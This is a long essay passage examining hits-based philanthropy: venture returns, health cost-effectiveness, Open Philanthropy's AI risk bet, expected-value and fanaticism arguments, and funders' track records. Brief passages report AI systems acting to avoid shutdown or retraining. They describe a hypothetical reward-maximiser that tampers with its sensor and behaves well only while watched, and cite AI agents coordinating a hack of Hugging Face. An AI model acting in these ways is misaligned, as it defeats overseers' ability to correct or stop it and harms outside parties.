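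The cases therefore show that a grant can do good worth thousands of times its cost, but not how often this happens. To estimate that, someone would have to choose a list of grants before looking at their results and then count the hits.

### What venture capital adds

Investors do have such counts. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (2014), by the economists William Kerr, Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf, covers a large sample of venture-funded startups. About 55% ended at a loss, while the 6% that returned more than five times the money invested produced about half of the gross returns. If returns follow a Pareto distribution, this implies an exponent of about 1.3, close to the value at which hits dominate.

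Unequal returns can still be poor, since a fund can get half of its proceeds from 6% of its companies and lose money overall. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* argues that a funder who selects badly would get roughly the results of the average project in the field, which may be worse than those of the best global health charities. The post also suggests that venture capital's success stories may suffer from survivorship bias too.

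Coefficient Giving argues that hits-based methods suit philanthropy even better than investing, because philanthropists can pursue long-term goals without needing financial returns. But investors also use those returns to find out when they were wrong. They can judge a startup by its customers, its valuation at each new round of investment and, eventually, its profits or losses. A policy paper or an averted catastrophe has no market price, so a philanthropist can keep believing in a bad bet for decades.

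Startup investors can lose no more than their stake, so they can reasonably focus mainly on the upside. A philanthropist who does the same will overrate projects whose worst outcomes are severe, because a grant can do harm well beyond its cost, usually to people other than the funder.

Venture investors who keep losing money find it hard to raise another fund, but a foundation with an endowment doesn't need new investors. Funders who choose projects badly can therefore stay in philanthropy much longer, so it is risky to assume that the average long shot in philanthropy is as good as the average venture investment.

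### Measured health programmes

Global health offers better data on the good done per dollar. In *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health* (2013), the philosopher Toby Ord examined estimates for 108 health interventions from *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, a large reference work. The estimates ranged from 0.02 to 300 years of healthy life per $1,000, with a median of 5. By these estimates, the best intervention does 60 times as much good per dollar as the median one and 15,000 times as much as the worst.

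Some of that spread is error. In 2011 GiveWell found calculation mistakes in the same reference work's estimate that treating intestinal worms costs $3.41 per healthy year. The corrected figure was about $326. At the published price, $1,000 buys 293 healthy years, close to the top of Ord's range, but at the corrected price it buys about 3, which is below the median.

If errors like this are unrelated to the true values, they make a set of estimates look more unequal than the truth. On a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the value by a fixed amount, the variance of the estimates equals the true variance plus the variance of the errors. If those two variances are equal, and the true values and errors both follow a bell curve on that scale, half of any apparent advantage is noise. A programme that looks 100 times as good as the typical one is then most likely still about 10 times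 as good (the square root of 100).

Estimates for speculative grants probably contain much larger errors than estimates for health programmes that have been tested in trials, so a funder should discount a very high estimate more heavily when the grant is speculative. If errors make up nine-tenths of the variance, an apparent advantage of 100 times shrinks to about 1.6 times.

Ord's figures show that programmes differ enormously in how much good they can be expected to do, which is a reason to choose carefully. But a donor could accept this, put everything into the best proven programme and never back a long shot. Hits-based giving makes sense only if the results of risky grants are very unequal in a way that nobody can fully predict, and if their average beats that proven programme, neither of which Ord's figures measure.

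### Guessing the exponent from a few cases

A funder could try to measure the exponent for its own kind of grant. The standard estimate of a Pareto exponent a has an error of roughly a/√n, where n is the number of results. If the true exponent is 1.5 and the funder has ten results, the error is about 0.47, so the plausible range runs from about 1.03 to 1.97. Across that range, the share of the good done by the top 10% of grants falls from 94% to 32%. The funder would need about 225 results to cut the error to 0.1.

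That calculation assumes a random sample with accurate measurements. There are at most four historical hits, chosen because they were famous, and their effects come in different units: tons of wheat, women with access to contraception, cases of paralysis, the views of judges. A large foundation may have thousands of grants, but it can rarely measure the good each one did, and in a very unequal distribution, misjudging one very large success can change the result. The exponent also varies from field to field. Vaccine research could have a few very large successes while grants to run clinics all do about equally well, so evidence from one field is of little use in deciding how much risk to take in the other.

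## Why AI risk qualified as a bet worth making

Open Philanthropy announced in 2016 that it would make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky presented the decision as an example of hits-based giving. He did not think the AI systems of the time posed these dangers, and he did not claim to know how the technology would develop. Few projects were ready for funding, so the bet that year consisted mostly of senior staff time, which was scarcer than money at the organisation.

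The argument for the bet has four premises: AI could transform the world within 20 years, it could cause a catastrophe in the process, few other funders were working on the danger, and useful work was already possible.

### The four premises, in 2016 and now

Karnofsky started as a sceptic. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he recalled that he first encountered the argument for AI risk in 2007 and wondered why so few experts seemed worried. He guessed that they had good reasons not to worry and were not bothering to debate the matter. After getting to know AI researchers better, he concluded that no field had the relevant expertise, because the problem mixed technical and social questions and matched no near-term concern. In his view, experts had overlooked the idea rather than examined and rejected it.

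In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Such a system would not need to resemble a human mind. It might do all the work of scientists in developing some other decisive technology, or do most of the jobs that existed in 2016 at about the cost of human labour. He put the chance of its arriving by 2036 at 10% or more. He was only fairly confident of that figure, but highly confident that a thorough investigation would arrive at 1% or more.

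He admitted this was hard for outsiders to check. In the survey he thought most useful, the median answer implied a 10% chance that by 2024 machines could do most human jobs as well as a typical person, but he suspected the researchers had answered without much thought. He relied more on long technical discussions with three friends in the field, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He had met them through GiveWell and effective altruism, and he warned that they were not a representative sample.

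This premise has held up well. The head of that grantmaking wrote in Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that transformative AI may arrive within a few years, citing rapid technical progress, AI agents that write software, and AI companies' revenue growth. The grantmaking head was still unsure of the dates and thought most of the work would be worth doing even if transformative AI took much longer to arrive.

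The second premise was that such AI could cause a global catastrophe, mainly in one of two ways. Dictators or terrorists might misuse it, or its developers might accidentally lose control of it. Karnofsky's example of an accident was a system that learns to maximise a reward signal. If it were capable enough, it could tamper with the sensor that reports the reward and then stop anyone from switching it off. This would formally solve its task, but in a way no developer would want. The system might also behave well in every test until it was able to tamper with the sensor and prevent a shutdown. Karnofsky's rough impression was that such accidents were not very likely overall, because people would take precautions. He gave no numerical probability of catastrophe in his 2016 posts.

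Open Philanthropy reported in its review of 2024 that leading models sometimes act strategically to avoid shutdown or retraining, and it called the evidence for the long-predicted risks suggestive but not conclusive. Coefficient Giving has since cited an incident in which OpenAI's agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Incidents like this make loss of control more plausible, but nobody can infer the probability of a global catastrophe from them.

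The premise about other funders has changed most. In 2016 only a few organisations worked on these risks, and the one other large private funder Karnofsky knew of, Elon Musk, had turned his attention to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Coefficient Giving alone now expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety work in 2026, and it is planning for a possible wave of new donors. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* argues for giving before that wave arrives. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient Giving staff member explains that other funders' money is still scarcer than its own, and that some good groups wait because nobody has time to investigate them. But returns diminish, and Coefficient Giving has already been funding this field for years.

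Karnofsky's biggest reservation had long been about the last premise, that useful work was possible. He used to think AI would change so much before it became dangerous that early technical research would be irrelevant. He changed his mind partly because a 20-year horizon made current methods more likely to matter, and partly because researchers could name problems to start on immediately. Even if the research led nowhere, it would bring more technically trained people into the field. His team also asked to speak with 35 AI researchers and spoke with 25, making a particular effort to reach critics. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, although a few prominent researchers who might have been sceptics declined to talk.

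The results so far are mixed. Open Philanthropy judged its early investments in building the field "very prescient in hindsight", but it expanded its technical grantmaking too slowly, partly because past technical grants had disappointed it. It now expects better returns from technical work because researchers can test predictions about dangerous behaviour on real models. It called policy progress in 2024 disappointing and had not foreseen how strongly opponents of safety regulation would organise.

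### The expected-value calculation

Let p be the probability of a catastrophe, f the fraction of that probability that a grant removes, and N the number of lives at stake. The grant then saves p × f × N lives in expectation, and dividing its cost by that number gives the cost per life saved.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose there is a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people alive. Someone could get that figure by multiplying Karnofsky's 10% chance of transformative AI by a 10% chance that it ends in catastrophe, though the second number is not his. If a $10 million grant removes one ten-thousandth of the risk, lowering it from 1% to 0.9999%, it saves an expected 0.01 × 0.0001 × 8 billion = 8,000 lives, at $1,250 each. If it removes only one millionth of the risk, it saves an expected 80 lives, at $125,000 each.

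| Fraction of the risk removed by $10 million | Lives saved, if the risk is 1% | Cost per life, if the risk is 1% | Cost per life, if the risk is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 80,000 | $125 | $1,250 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8,000 | $1,250 | $12,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 800 | $12,500 | $125,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 80 | $125,000 | $1,250,000 |

GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* puts the cost of saving a life at $3,500 to $5,500, depending on the charity, for money it directed in 2022–2024. The AI grant does roughly three to four times as much good per dollar if it saves a life for $1,250, but less than a twentieth as much if the cost is $125,000. With a 1% risk, the two kinds of giving do equal good per dollar when $10 million removes between 1/44,000 and 1/28,000 of the risk. This comparison slightly favors the AI grant because GiveWell's charities mostly save young children, who have more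 years ahead of them than the average person.

The alternative is also getting more expensive. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) reports that GiveWell has cut its minimum standard from 8x to 6x in its own units, so a life saved at that minimum costs about a third more than before. Coefficient Giving has also halved its bar for global health from about 2,000x to about 1,000x, so it will now pay up to $100 for a year of healthy life. (The 2,000x in its general account of cost-effectiveness predates this change.) Both changes make AI grants look better, but they are small compared with the hundredfold gap between the two values of f in the illustration.

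No experiment could determine the value of f. A catastrophe with a 1% chance will probably not happen whether or not anyone makes the grant. To detect a fall from 1% to 0.9999% with ordinary statistical confidence, a researcher would have to observe about 80 billion worlds with the grant and 80 billion without it.

A funder can restate f as a question about the whole field. If $10 billion of work did a thousand times as much as $10 million, it would have to remove roughly 2% to 4% of the total risk to match GiveWell's charities. That percentage is easier to argue about than one part in 40,000, and many people who accept that AI is dangerous would find it modest. But whether the work could remove that much risk is still a guess, because nobody has solved the problems involved. Returns also diminish, so a grant made late in the field's growth will do less per dollar than the average.

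Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities, a research group, reached a similar conclusion in 2023 with a more detailed model. The model covers existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin) from any source, and counts only people who live in the next 120 to 180 years. Duffy found that projects to reduce this risk are at least ten times as cost-effective as the Against Malaria Foundation if they remove more than about 1.5 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of risk per $1 billion. The stronger grant in the illustration removes 1 basis point per $1 billion, and the weaker one removes 0.01.

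Duffy tested twelve sets of assumptions. The expected benefit ranged from 13 to more than 67,000 years of healthy life per $1,000, compared with 19 for the malaria charity. She judged the top end implausible, but even among the sets of assumptions she considered possible, the highest estimate was over 60 times the lowest. She noted that many of the inputs were guesses or considered judgements.

### Tiny chances of enormous value

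The illustration counts only people alive today. A funder who also counts future people gets a far larger N. Suppose extinction would prevent a million times as many lives as there are people today. A $10 million grant would then need to remove only one ten-billionth of the 1% risk to save a life for $1,250. A large enough future makes up for however little the grant seems likely to achieve, so no clinic or hen-welfare campaign can match its expected value.

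Philosophers call a theory fanatical if, for any guaranteed benefit, it prefers a tiny chance of some much greater one. Nick Bostrom illustrated the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises him an immense reward in return. Pascal thinks the man is almost certainly lying, but the promised reward is so large that its expected value exceeds the wallet's contents, and he hands over the wallet. Critics say spending on AI risk follows the same logic.

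Karnofsky's argument is less vulnerable to this objection than it looks, because neither a 10% chance of transformative AI nor a 1% chance of catastrophe is minute. The chance that one particular grant prevents the catastrophe is minute, at one in a million in the favourable version of the illustration, but many small contributions to a real problem can add up to a substantial one. A single vote in a large election has a similarly small chance of changing the result, and few people consider voting a case of Pascal's mugging.

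The argument does not have to rely on an immense future either. Duffy cites Eli Lifland's estimate that saving the life of someone alive today through work on catastrophic risks costs $125 to $1,250. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* argues that governments should spend more on such risks, based on the kind of standard cost-benefit analysis they already apply to other policies.

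But this defence works only if f is large enough. If $10 million removes a millionth of the risk, saving present lives cannot justify the grant. A funder who makes it anyway is relying on the value of future people, so the objection applies in full. Lifland himself thought that ranking existential risk above other causes on cost-effectiveness probably requires giving future generations some weight.

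Some philosophers, including Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, reply that every way of avoiding fanaticism is also hard to accept. A simplified version of the argument in their paper, *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, starts with the certainty of saving one life. Trading that for a 99% chance of saving ten lives seems better. Each further trade lowers the probability by 1% of its current value and multiplies the lives by ten, and each looks as good as the first. After 1,000 trades, the chance of saving anyone is about 1 in 23,000, and the number of lives is a 1 followed by a thousand zeros.

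A person who accepts every trade ends up preferring that gamble to the certain life, and with more trades would accept any probability, however small. To avoid this, the person must at some stage turn down ten times the benefit because of a tiny loss of probability, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. In *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), Hayden Wilkinson goes further and argues that fanaticism is the most acceptable option. He points out that under some theories that reject it, the right choice today depends on how well people lived in an ancient civilisation that the choice cannot affect.

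These arguments show that rejecting fanaticism has drawbacks, but they don't require a funder to give all its money to the cause with the largest imaginable stakes. Open Philanthropy never did so, and dividing its money between worldviews limits how much of it can depend on any one calculation. The arguments also take the probabilities as given, whereas Pascal could have asked whether the size of the mugger's promise was a reason to trust him less.

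### Choosing the highest estimate

Anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value will, on average, get less than estimated. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this problem the "optimizer's curse" in 2006. Suppose ten grants would each save exactly 100 lives, and staff estimate each one without bias but with a random error of typically 50 lives in either direction. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 177, so a funder who picks that grant will expect about 77 lives too many. The overestimate grows with the number of grants considered. With 100 grants, the highest estimate will average about 225.

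Open Philanthropy's staff considered a long list of causes before settling on AI, which Karnofsky called "something of an outlier" in importance. Because such estimates of importance are uncertain, an outlier is also the one most likely to contain a large error.

Karnofsky had explained the remedy himself in a 2011 essay for GiveWell, *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)*. The funder should combine each estimate with a prior, which is what it would have expected of such a project before seeing the estimate. If both follow a bell curve, the adjusted estimate is

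μ + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (x − μ)

where x is the estimate, μ is the average of the prior, τ² is the variance of true values around that average, and σ² is the variance of the estimate's error. The larger the error, the closer the result stays to the prior.

This correction shrinks the apparent advantage of the best health programmes, and on the same logarithmic scale it greatly shrinks that of the AI grant. Suppose the funder's prior for a typical project is $50,000 per life, so that an estimate of $1,250 looks 40 times as good. If error accounts for half of the variance, the adjusted cost is about $7,900 per life, which is worse than any of GiveWell's top charities. If error accounts for nine-tenths, the cost is about $35,000. The grant beats the most expensive of those charities only if error accounts for less than about 40% of the variance. These figures are medians, and the expected values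 are somewhat better because the remaining uncertainty is skewed towards very good results.

By the same formula, once the mugger's claims are extravagant, a bigger promise is worth less. If the prior has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the typical error is as large as the estimate x itself, the adjusted estimate is x / (1 + x²). A claim of 1 becomes 0.5, a claim of 10 becomes about 0.1, and a claim of 100 becomes about 0.01.

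By 2016 Karnofsky was backing a cause whose estimates this method would discount heavily. He did not withdraw the essay's warning, but he had come to trust reasoning more when no feedback was available. He wrote that he used to be pessimistic about any project that could not learn by trial and error, but that the history of philanthropy had changed his mind. He had found many people who seemed to have achieved remarkable things mainly by thinking ahead, and he believed there were enough of them even after allowing for survivorship bias. He still thought feedback was very valuable, but funders cannot get feedback on whether a grant prevented the end of civilisation.

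A better defence of the AI grant is that the bell curve is the wrong prior for a hits-based funder. If true values follow a Pareto distribution instead, very high estimates are more often real. With an exponent of 1.5 and errors that are typically a factor of 2.7 either way, the expected value of a project with a very high estimate is the estimate divided by about 2.7, so the discount no longer grows with the estimate. (In general the divisor is e^((a − ½)s²), where a is the exponent and s is the standard deviation of the error in natural logarithms.) But if errors are typically tenfold, the divisor rises to about 200. At an apparent cost of $1,250 per life, the grant still looks worthwhile after the first discount but not after the second, and tenfold errors seem quite possible for a number like f.

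As a rougher check, a cautious funder could replace Karnofsky's 10% chance of transformative AI with the 1% chance about which he was highly confident. The risk of catastrophe in the illustration would then fall to 0.1%, and the cost per life would rise from $1,250 to $12,500. Karnofsky also preferred work that would be useful in many scenarios to work that relied on one precise forecast, which limits the damage if an estimate is wrong.

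### Grants that make things worse

The formula p × f × N assumes that f is positive, but Karnofsky thought it would be "easy to do harm while trying to do good" in this cause. In 2016 he worried mostly about slowing AI down for no good reason. Publicity about the risks could lead to crude media coverage and then to premature regulation, at a time when he believed AI systems posed few dangers and did significant good. Publicity, or funding a line of safety research without AI researchers' support, could also turn those researchers against the whole subject.

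Part of this worry seems to have come true. Open Philanthropy wrote that the original version of a California AI safety bill had mobilised some thoughtful and influential opponents, and it wondered whether safety advocates had overstepped in ways that added to the backlash.

Many critics fear that money meant to make AI safer also speeds up its development. Research that makes a system follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell, and a programme that trains safety researchers may supply staff to the companies racing to build the technology. The hardest example is Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, made mainly to secure a partnership that would give Open Philanthropy a say in OpenAI's approach to safety. Critics argue that the grant helped an organisation that went on to accelerate the race, while defenders answer that OpenAI would have grown anyway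 and that a voice inside it was worth having. The two sides disagree about whether the grant raised or lowered the risk.

The possibility of harm lowers a grant's expected value. Let q be the probability that a grant's effect is good, given that it has one, and let k be the size of the harm when it backfires, relative to the benefit when it succeeds. The expected benefit is then multiplied by q − (1 − q)k. If the harm would be as large as the benefit, a grant with q = 90% keeps 80% of its expected value, and one with q = 55% keeps only 10%. If q is below 50%, the grant does more harm than good in expectation.

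Duffy's model shows the effect in a milder form because it assumes that a backfire does less harm than a success does good. Two of its scenarios differ only in the chance that an effect is good. The project yields 188 years of healthy life per $1,000 when that chance is 90%, and 88 when it is 55%. If the funder is even slightly averse to making matters worse, every project with a 45% chance of backfiring becomes worse than doing nothing. A risk-neutral funder would not apply that extra penalty, but it would still need to estimate the chance of a good effect accurately.

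Karnofsky's safeguard against doing harm was to consult widely before committing to large grants, both with leading AI researchers and with the people most worried about the risks. He also argued that staying out would not guarantee safety, because the subject had already attracted enough attention that clumsy regulation might come anyway, and careful analysis could help prevent it. Coefficient Giving now looks for projects "where the worst case is acceptable". That test is hard to apply to AI, where the worst case for some grants is that they hasten the catastrophe they were meant to prevent. Pointing to the size of the stakes does not help either, because larger stakes multiply the harm as much as the benefit.

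## Judging a record in which most grants may fail

A hits-based funder can explain any single result by calling a success a hit and a failure one of the many it expected. Critics object that this reasoning can excuse any failure, because no outcome could show the funder to be wrong.

The objection is correct about single grants. It is weaker when applied to a long list of grants, because the funder also believes that hits come often enough to make up for the failures, and a long run without a hit is evidence against that belief.

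### How many failures are too many

Suppose 10% of a funder's grants are hits and each grant's result is independent of the others. Thirty grants will then include no hits about 4% of the time (0.9^30). If only 2% are hits, this will happen about 55% of the time (0.98^30). Thirty failures are therefore about 13 times as likely at the lower rate, so a person who first thought the two rates equally likely should be 93% confident in the lower one after seeing 30 failures.

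The difference between a 10% and a 2% hit rate can decide whether the strategy works. If a hit does 30 times as much good as a safe grant and the other long shots do nothing, long shots do more good on average than safe grants at the 10% rate but less at the 2% rate.

This test works only if the funder defined a hit before the results came in. Suppose each grant has ten possible impressive outcomes, each with an independent 2% chance, and the funder decides afterwards to count any of them as a hit. About 18% of grants will then look like hits, and a set of 30 will almost certainly include at least one.

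The test also fails if the grants are not independent. Suppose all 30 depend on one assumption that has an even chance of being true. If it is true, each grant has a 20% chance of being a hit, and if it is false, they all fail. The average hit rate is still 10%, but the chance of no hits rises from 4% to 50%.

| Average hit rate | Chance of no hit, 30 independent grants | Chance of no hit, 30 grants sharing an assumption |
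|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 50% |
| 2% | 55% | 65% |

When the grants share an assumption, they are closer to one bet than to 30. Thirty failures are then only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, so they hardly help distinguish the two rates and mostly suggest that the assumption was false.

Many AI safety grants could fail for the same reason. Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* reports more than 570 grants. If each had an independent 1% chance of being a hit, the chance of having no hits would be only about 0.3%. But most of the grants depend on researchers finding ways to prevent a catastrophe before very capable AI arrives, and on companies or governments using what they find. If companies ignored the research, hundreds of well-run technical projects would fail together.

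Defining a hit is just as hard, because even a large reduction in risk by the whole field would be very hard to detect. Suppose safety work has cut the chance of an AI catastrophe this century from 10% to 8%. The chance of avoiding one would be 92% if the work helped and 90% if it had no effect, so a century without a catastrophe would hardly be evidence either way. A catastrophe would also be weak evidence that the work had failed, since there was still an 8% chance of one if the work helped.

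A funder can still define a hit by some earlier result, such as leading AI companies adopting a safety method. People can check whether that happened but may disagree about whether it made a catastrophe less likely.

### The hits Coefficient Giving claims and the misses it admits

Coefficient Giving cites three examples of its own hits. The first is its support for David Baker, a biochemist at the University of Washington who designs new proteins. Baker wanted to use machine learning, then unproven in his field, and struggled to find steady funding for it. Open Philanthropy made the first of several large grants to his laboratory in 2017. The laboratory later built ProteinMPNN and RFdiffusion, two AI tools that protein designers now use widely, and Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

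The prize is good evidence of scientific importance, but Baker was already a leader in the field and might later have found the money elsewhere. Patients have also yet to benefit. Open Philanthropy described his work on syphilis, hepatitis C, snakebite and malaria as potentially high-impact.

The second example is housing reform. Open Philanthropy was the first major funder of the movement to loosen zoning rules. New York's planning department expects the city's 2024 reform to create 80,000 homes over 15 years. The campaigners clearly achieved something, because the reform passed, but the number of homes is a forecast.

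The third example, cage-free campaigns, has the most checkable results. Grantees won promises from more than 2,700 companies to stop using eggs from caged hens, and Coefficient Giving estimates that this improves the lives of over 250 million birds a year. The promises offer a clear test because a company either stops buying the eggs by its deadline or does not. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, cited a report in one of its newsletters that companies had kept 92% of the promises due in 2024. That figure comes from the Open Wing Alliance, a grantee, so an independent count would be better evidence.

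Coefficient Giving also admits several misses. To fight malaria, it has funded work on gene drives, genetic changes designed to spread through wild mosquito populations. This work has advanced the science but has not yet saved any lives. Advocacy for pandemic preparedness after COVID-19 won little of the funding it sought. Many of Coefficient Giving's science projects finish without advancing their field, and others stall.

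A project without a deadline can be called promising indefinitely, which makes it hard to judge whether gene drives have failed or just not succeeded yet. After the same ten years of work, a critic could call the project a failure and a supporter could call it an unfinished success.

Berger also regrets some grants his organisation did not make. He wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that it had missed several chances to fund work on lead poisoning sooner. A review of past grants would never reveal such a mistake, though missing a hit can be as great a loss as funding many failures.

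Like the famous historical hits, these examples can't give a hit rate, because the funder chose them after seeing the results. None of the three is an AI safety grant. Berger did include AI safety in a separate list of the organisation's biggest wins in March 2026, crediting the organisation with jumpstarting the field. The other wins on his list were lives saved by proven health programmes, late-stage trials of a malaria vaccine, new housing laws and better conditions for farm animals. The people or animals who benefit from those wins can be identified, whereas the AI safety win is the existence of a field.

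### Berger's assessment of the AI programme

Berger gave his most detailed verdict on the AI work in Open Philanthropy's review of 2024, published in March 2025. He was pleased with the early field-building but unhappy with much of the rest.

He called the early investments prescient right after quoting Karnofsky's 2016 forecast about transformative AI. In September 2026 he told Smith that the early bets had "aged really well". The forecast looks accurate, and it supports the decision to enter the field. But it would look just as accurate if every grant had gone to a useless project, so it isn't evidence that the grants reduced the risk.

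Better evidence comes from what the grantees built. Berger gives the example of ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which trains people for research in AI safety. It was a student side project when Open Philanthropy first granted it $250,000 in 2019, and its first cohort under that name had five fellows. It now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each. MATS reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger disclosed that his wife works at MATS.

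So much growth from such a small grant is impressive. But it is unclear how many of those alumni would have entered the field anyway, since MATS accepts only 4–7% of applicants and presumably picks people who are already able and committed.

Berger was more critical of the technical research programme, which had grown too slowly after disappointing early grants. Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to it in 2024, about half for tests of what AI agents can do. The organisation had struggled to hire senior staff, and no one had been clearly in charge of information security, such as protecting AI models from theft, even though it had recognised the importance of this early on.

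In 2025 the organisation more than tripled its technical grantmaking, to $157 million across more than 200 grants. A sceptic could see the unfalsifiability problem here, because disappointing results led to more spending. Berger's reason was that researchers can now test their predictions on real models. That is sensible but could turn out to be wrong, and he wrote that it remained to be seen how the expansion would go.

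Berger reported clear setbacks on policy. California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill, and a much-discussed series of forums in the US Senate led to no meaningful AI legislation in 2024. The French government, which hosted the next international AI safety summit, renamed it and sidelined safety. Berger could not say how much of the organised opposition to safety regulation was inevitable, so it is unclear how much these setbacks count against the grants.

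### How well the staff forecast

Staff predictions offer a more systematic record. Open Philanthropy began recording numerical forecasts in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. Prieto (2022) analysed the results in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* Staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022. Of these, 1,345 were ready for scoring, and staff had marked 743 as true or false.

Prieto used the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy's staff scored 0.217, only a little better than always answering 50%. A forecaster who gave every event either a 68% or a 32% chance would score about the same, if those chances were accurate.

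The staff were fairly well calibrated, meaning that events they called 60% likely happened about 60% of the time. The main exception was predictions made with more than 90% confidence, of which only slightly more than half came true. There were only eight of these, but a forecaster who is right 95% of the time would get three or more out of eight wrong less than 1% of the time.

Staff were weak at telling likely events from unlikely ones, a skill forecasters call resolution. They scored 0.037 out of a possible 0.25. They usually spent seconds or minutes on a forecast, and Prieto was unsure whether spending longer would be worth the effort.

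Forecasts of unlikely events are especially relevant to a hits-based funder. Events that staff gave less than a 10% chance, and 6% on average, happened 12% of the time. This may not mean that staff are too pessimistic about long shots in general, because few of these predictions concerned hits. Many were about whether a grantee would hire people or open an office on time, and about half looked no more than two years ahead.

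Some predictions also depended on the funder's own opinion. Staff gave an 80% chance in one that Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant, and a 75% chance in another that an expert it trusted would think highly of the work. Staff could make accurate predictions of this kind even if the projects they funded did no good.

The scoring had problems too. The person who made a prediction usually decided whether it had come true. Another 487 predictions were overdue for scoring, many because staff scored them only when a grant came up for renewal, so the 743 scored predictions were not a random sample. Long-range forecasts did as well as short-range ones, but Prieto suspected that staff avoided long-range questions that looked too hard.

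Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked at past attempts to predict events ten or more years ahead and found it difficult to learn much from them, partly because many were too vague to score. GiveWell (2024) announced that it would score all its forecasts every year, and that it was also comparing the results of past grants with what it had expected. Making the same comparison for AI safety grants would be more informative than another set of Brier scores, but much harder than it is for GiveWell, which funds programmes with measurable effects on health.

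### Outsiders who tried to keep score

Peter Hurford proposed a direct test of hits-based giving in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*. A volunteer would identify the 20 largest funders of foreign aid between 1975 and 2000, then pick five that took big risks and five that relied on evidence. From each funder's ten largest grants, the volunteer would choose two that looked especially promising and two that looked average. Hurford and a colleague would then rank the 40 grants without knowing who had made them.

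Hurford first offered $1,500 for the work and later raised the offer to $2,000. He gave up in August 2017 because most foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and the records that did exist usually started after 2000.

The study might not have settled the question anyway. If 2% of risky grants are hits, a random sample of 20 will include no hits about two-thirds of the time. Looking only at each funder's largest grants would also have missed anything like McCormick's first $40,000 cheque for the pill.

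Open Philanthropy gave about $200 million to criminal justice reform in the United States between 2013 and 2021. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster and researcher, estimated the programme's value in *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy’s Bet On Criminal Justice Reform* (2022). He modelled a campaign costing $2 billion to $20 billion with a 1–10% chance of cutting the prison population by 25–75%. He first estimated an average cost of $76,000 per year of healthy life. After readers pointed out an error, he revised this to $8,160, compared with $245 for the Against Malaria Foundation.

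Averaging the possible costs per healthy year makes a hits-based grant look far worse than it is, and this error is easy to make with long shots. Suppose a $1,000 grant is equally likely to produce 1 healthy year or 99. The cost per year is $1,000 in the first case and about $10 in the second, which averages to $505. But the grant produces 50 years in expectation, so it costs $20 per expected year.

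Even after the correction, the campaign was about 33 times as expensive per healthy year as malaria nets. The narrower goal of closing Rikers Island, a New York jail, was much cheaper at $837 per healthy year, close to Sempere's $690 for direct cash transfers. His inputs were subjective, and he left out both crimes by released prisoners and the money that governments save on prisons. He was estimating what such a campaign could achieve rather than measuring the results of Open Philanthropy's grants.

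Open Philanthropy had reached a similar but milder conclusion. Sempere cites a 2020 interview in which Chloe Cockburn, who ran the programme, said that Open Philanthropy considered the programme's grants about a quarter as valuable as donations to GiveWell's top charities. In 2021 Open Philanthropy turned the programme into a separate organisation, Just Impact, with $50 million to start. It said in *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization* that it hoped other funders would help the new organisation have even more impact.

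Open Philanthropy therefore did act on evidence against a hits-based programme, but it did so because health charities offered a better use of the money, not because it had counted too few hits. Sempere thinks it was also slow to act. Its grants to criminal justice reform rose sharply in the months after it wrote, in 2019, that GiveWell's charities were getting harder to beat. Earlier that year, in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Karnofsky still saw "hints of impact" in the programme. The programme's staff had written an internal review, which Open Philanthropy had not published, and Karnofsky planned a new team to assess such reviews with some independence.

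The AI safety grants have had less outside scrutiny. Open Philanthropy (2017) reviewed one of its own early grants, which gave the Future of Life Institute $1,186,000 for research projects, about a year and a half after the projects began. By then, Daniel Dewey, who had helped the institute run the competition for the money, had joined Open Philanthropy's staff.

Giving What We Can, which advises donors on where to give, has evaluated other funders in this area. In *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund*, Townsend (2023) recommended the fund after reading public statements, internal documents and the reasoning behind a selection of grants. Such a review can show whether a funder thinks carefully, but not whether its grants worked. When Giving What We Can evaluated the Long-Term Future Fund, it acknowledged conflicts of interest, limited access to information and a lack of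 expertise in the subject. According to *GWWC’s 2025 evaluations of evaluators*, both funds were among its next priorities to re-evaluate.

No independent evaluation from 2025 or 2026 appears to score the results of Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants, although its spending on them has grown several times over.

### What outsiders could check

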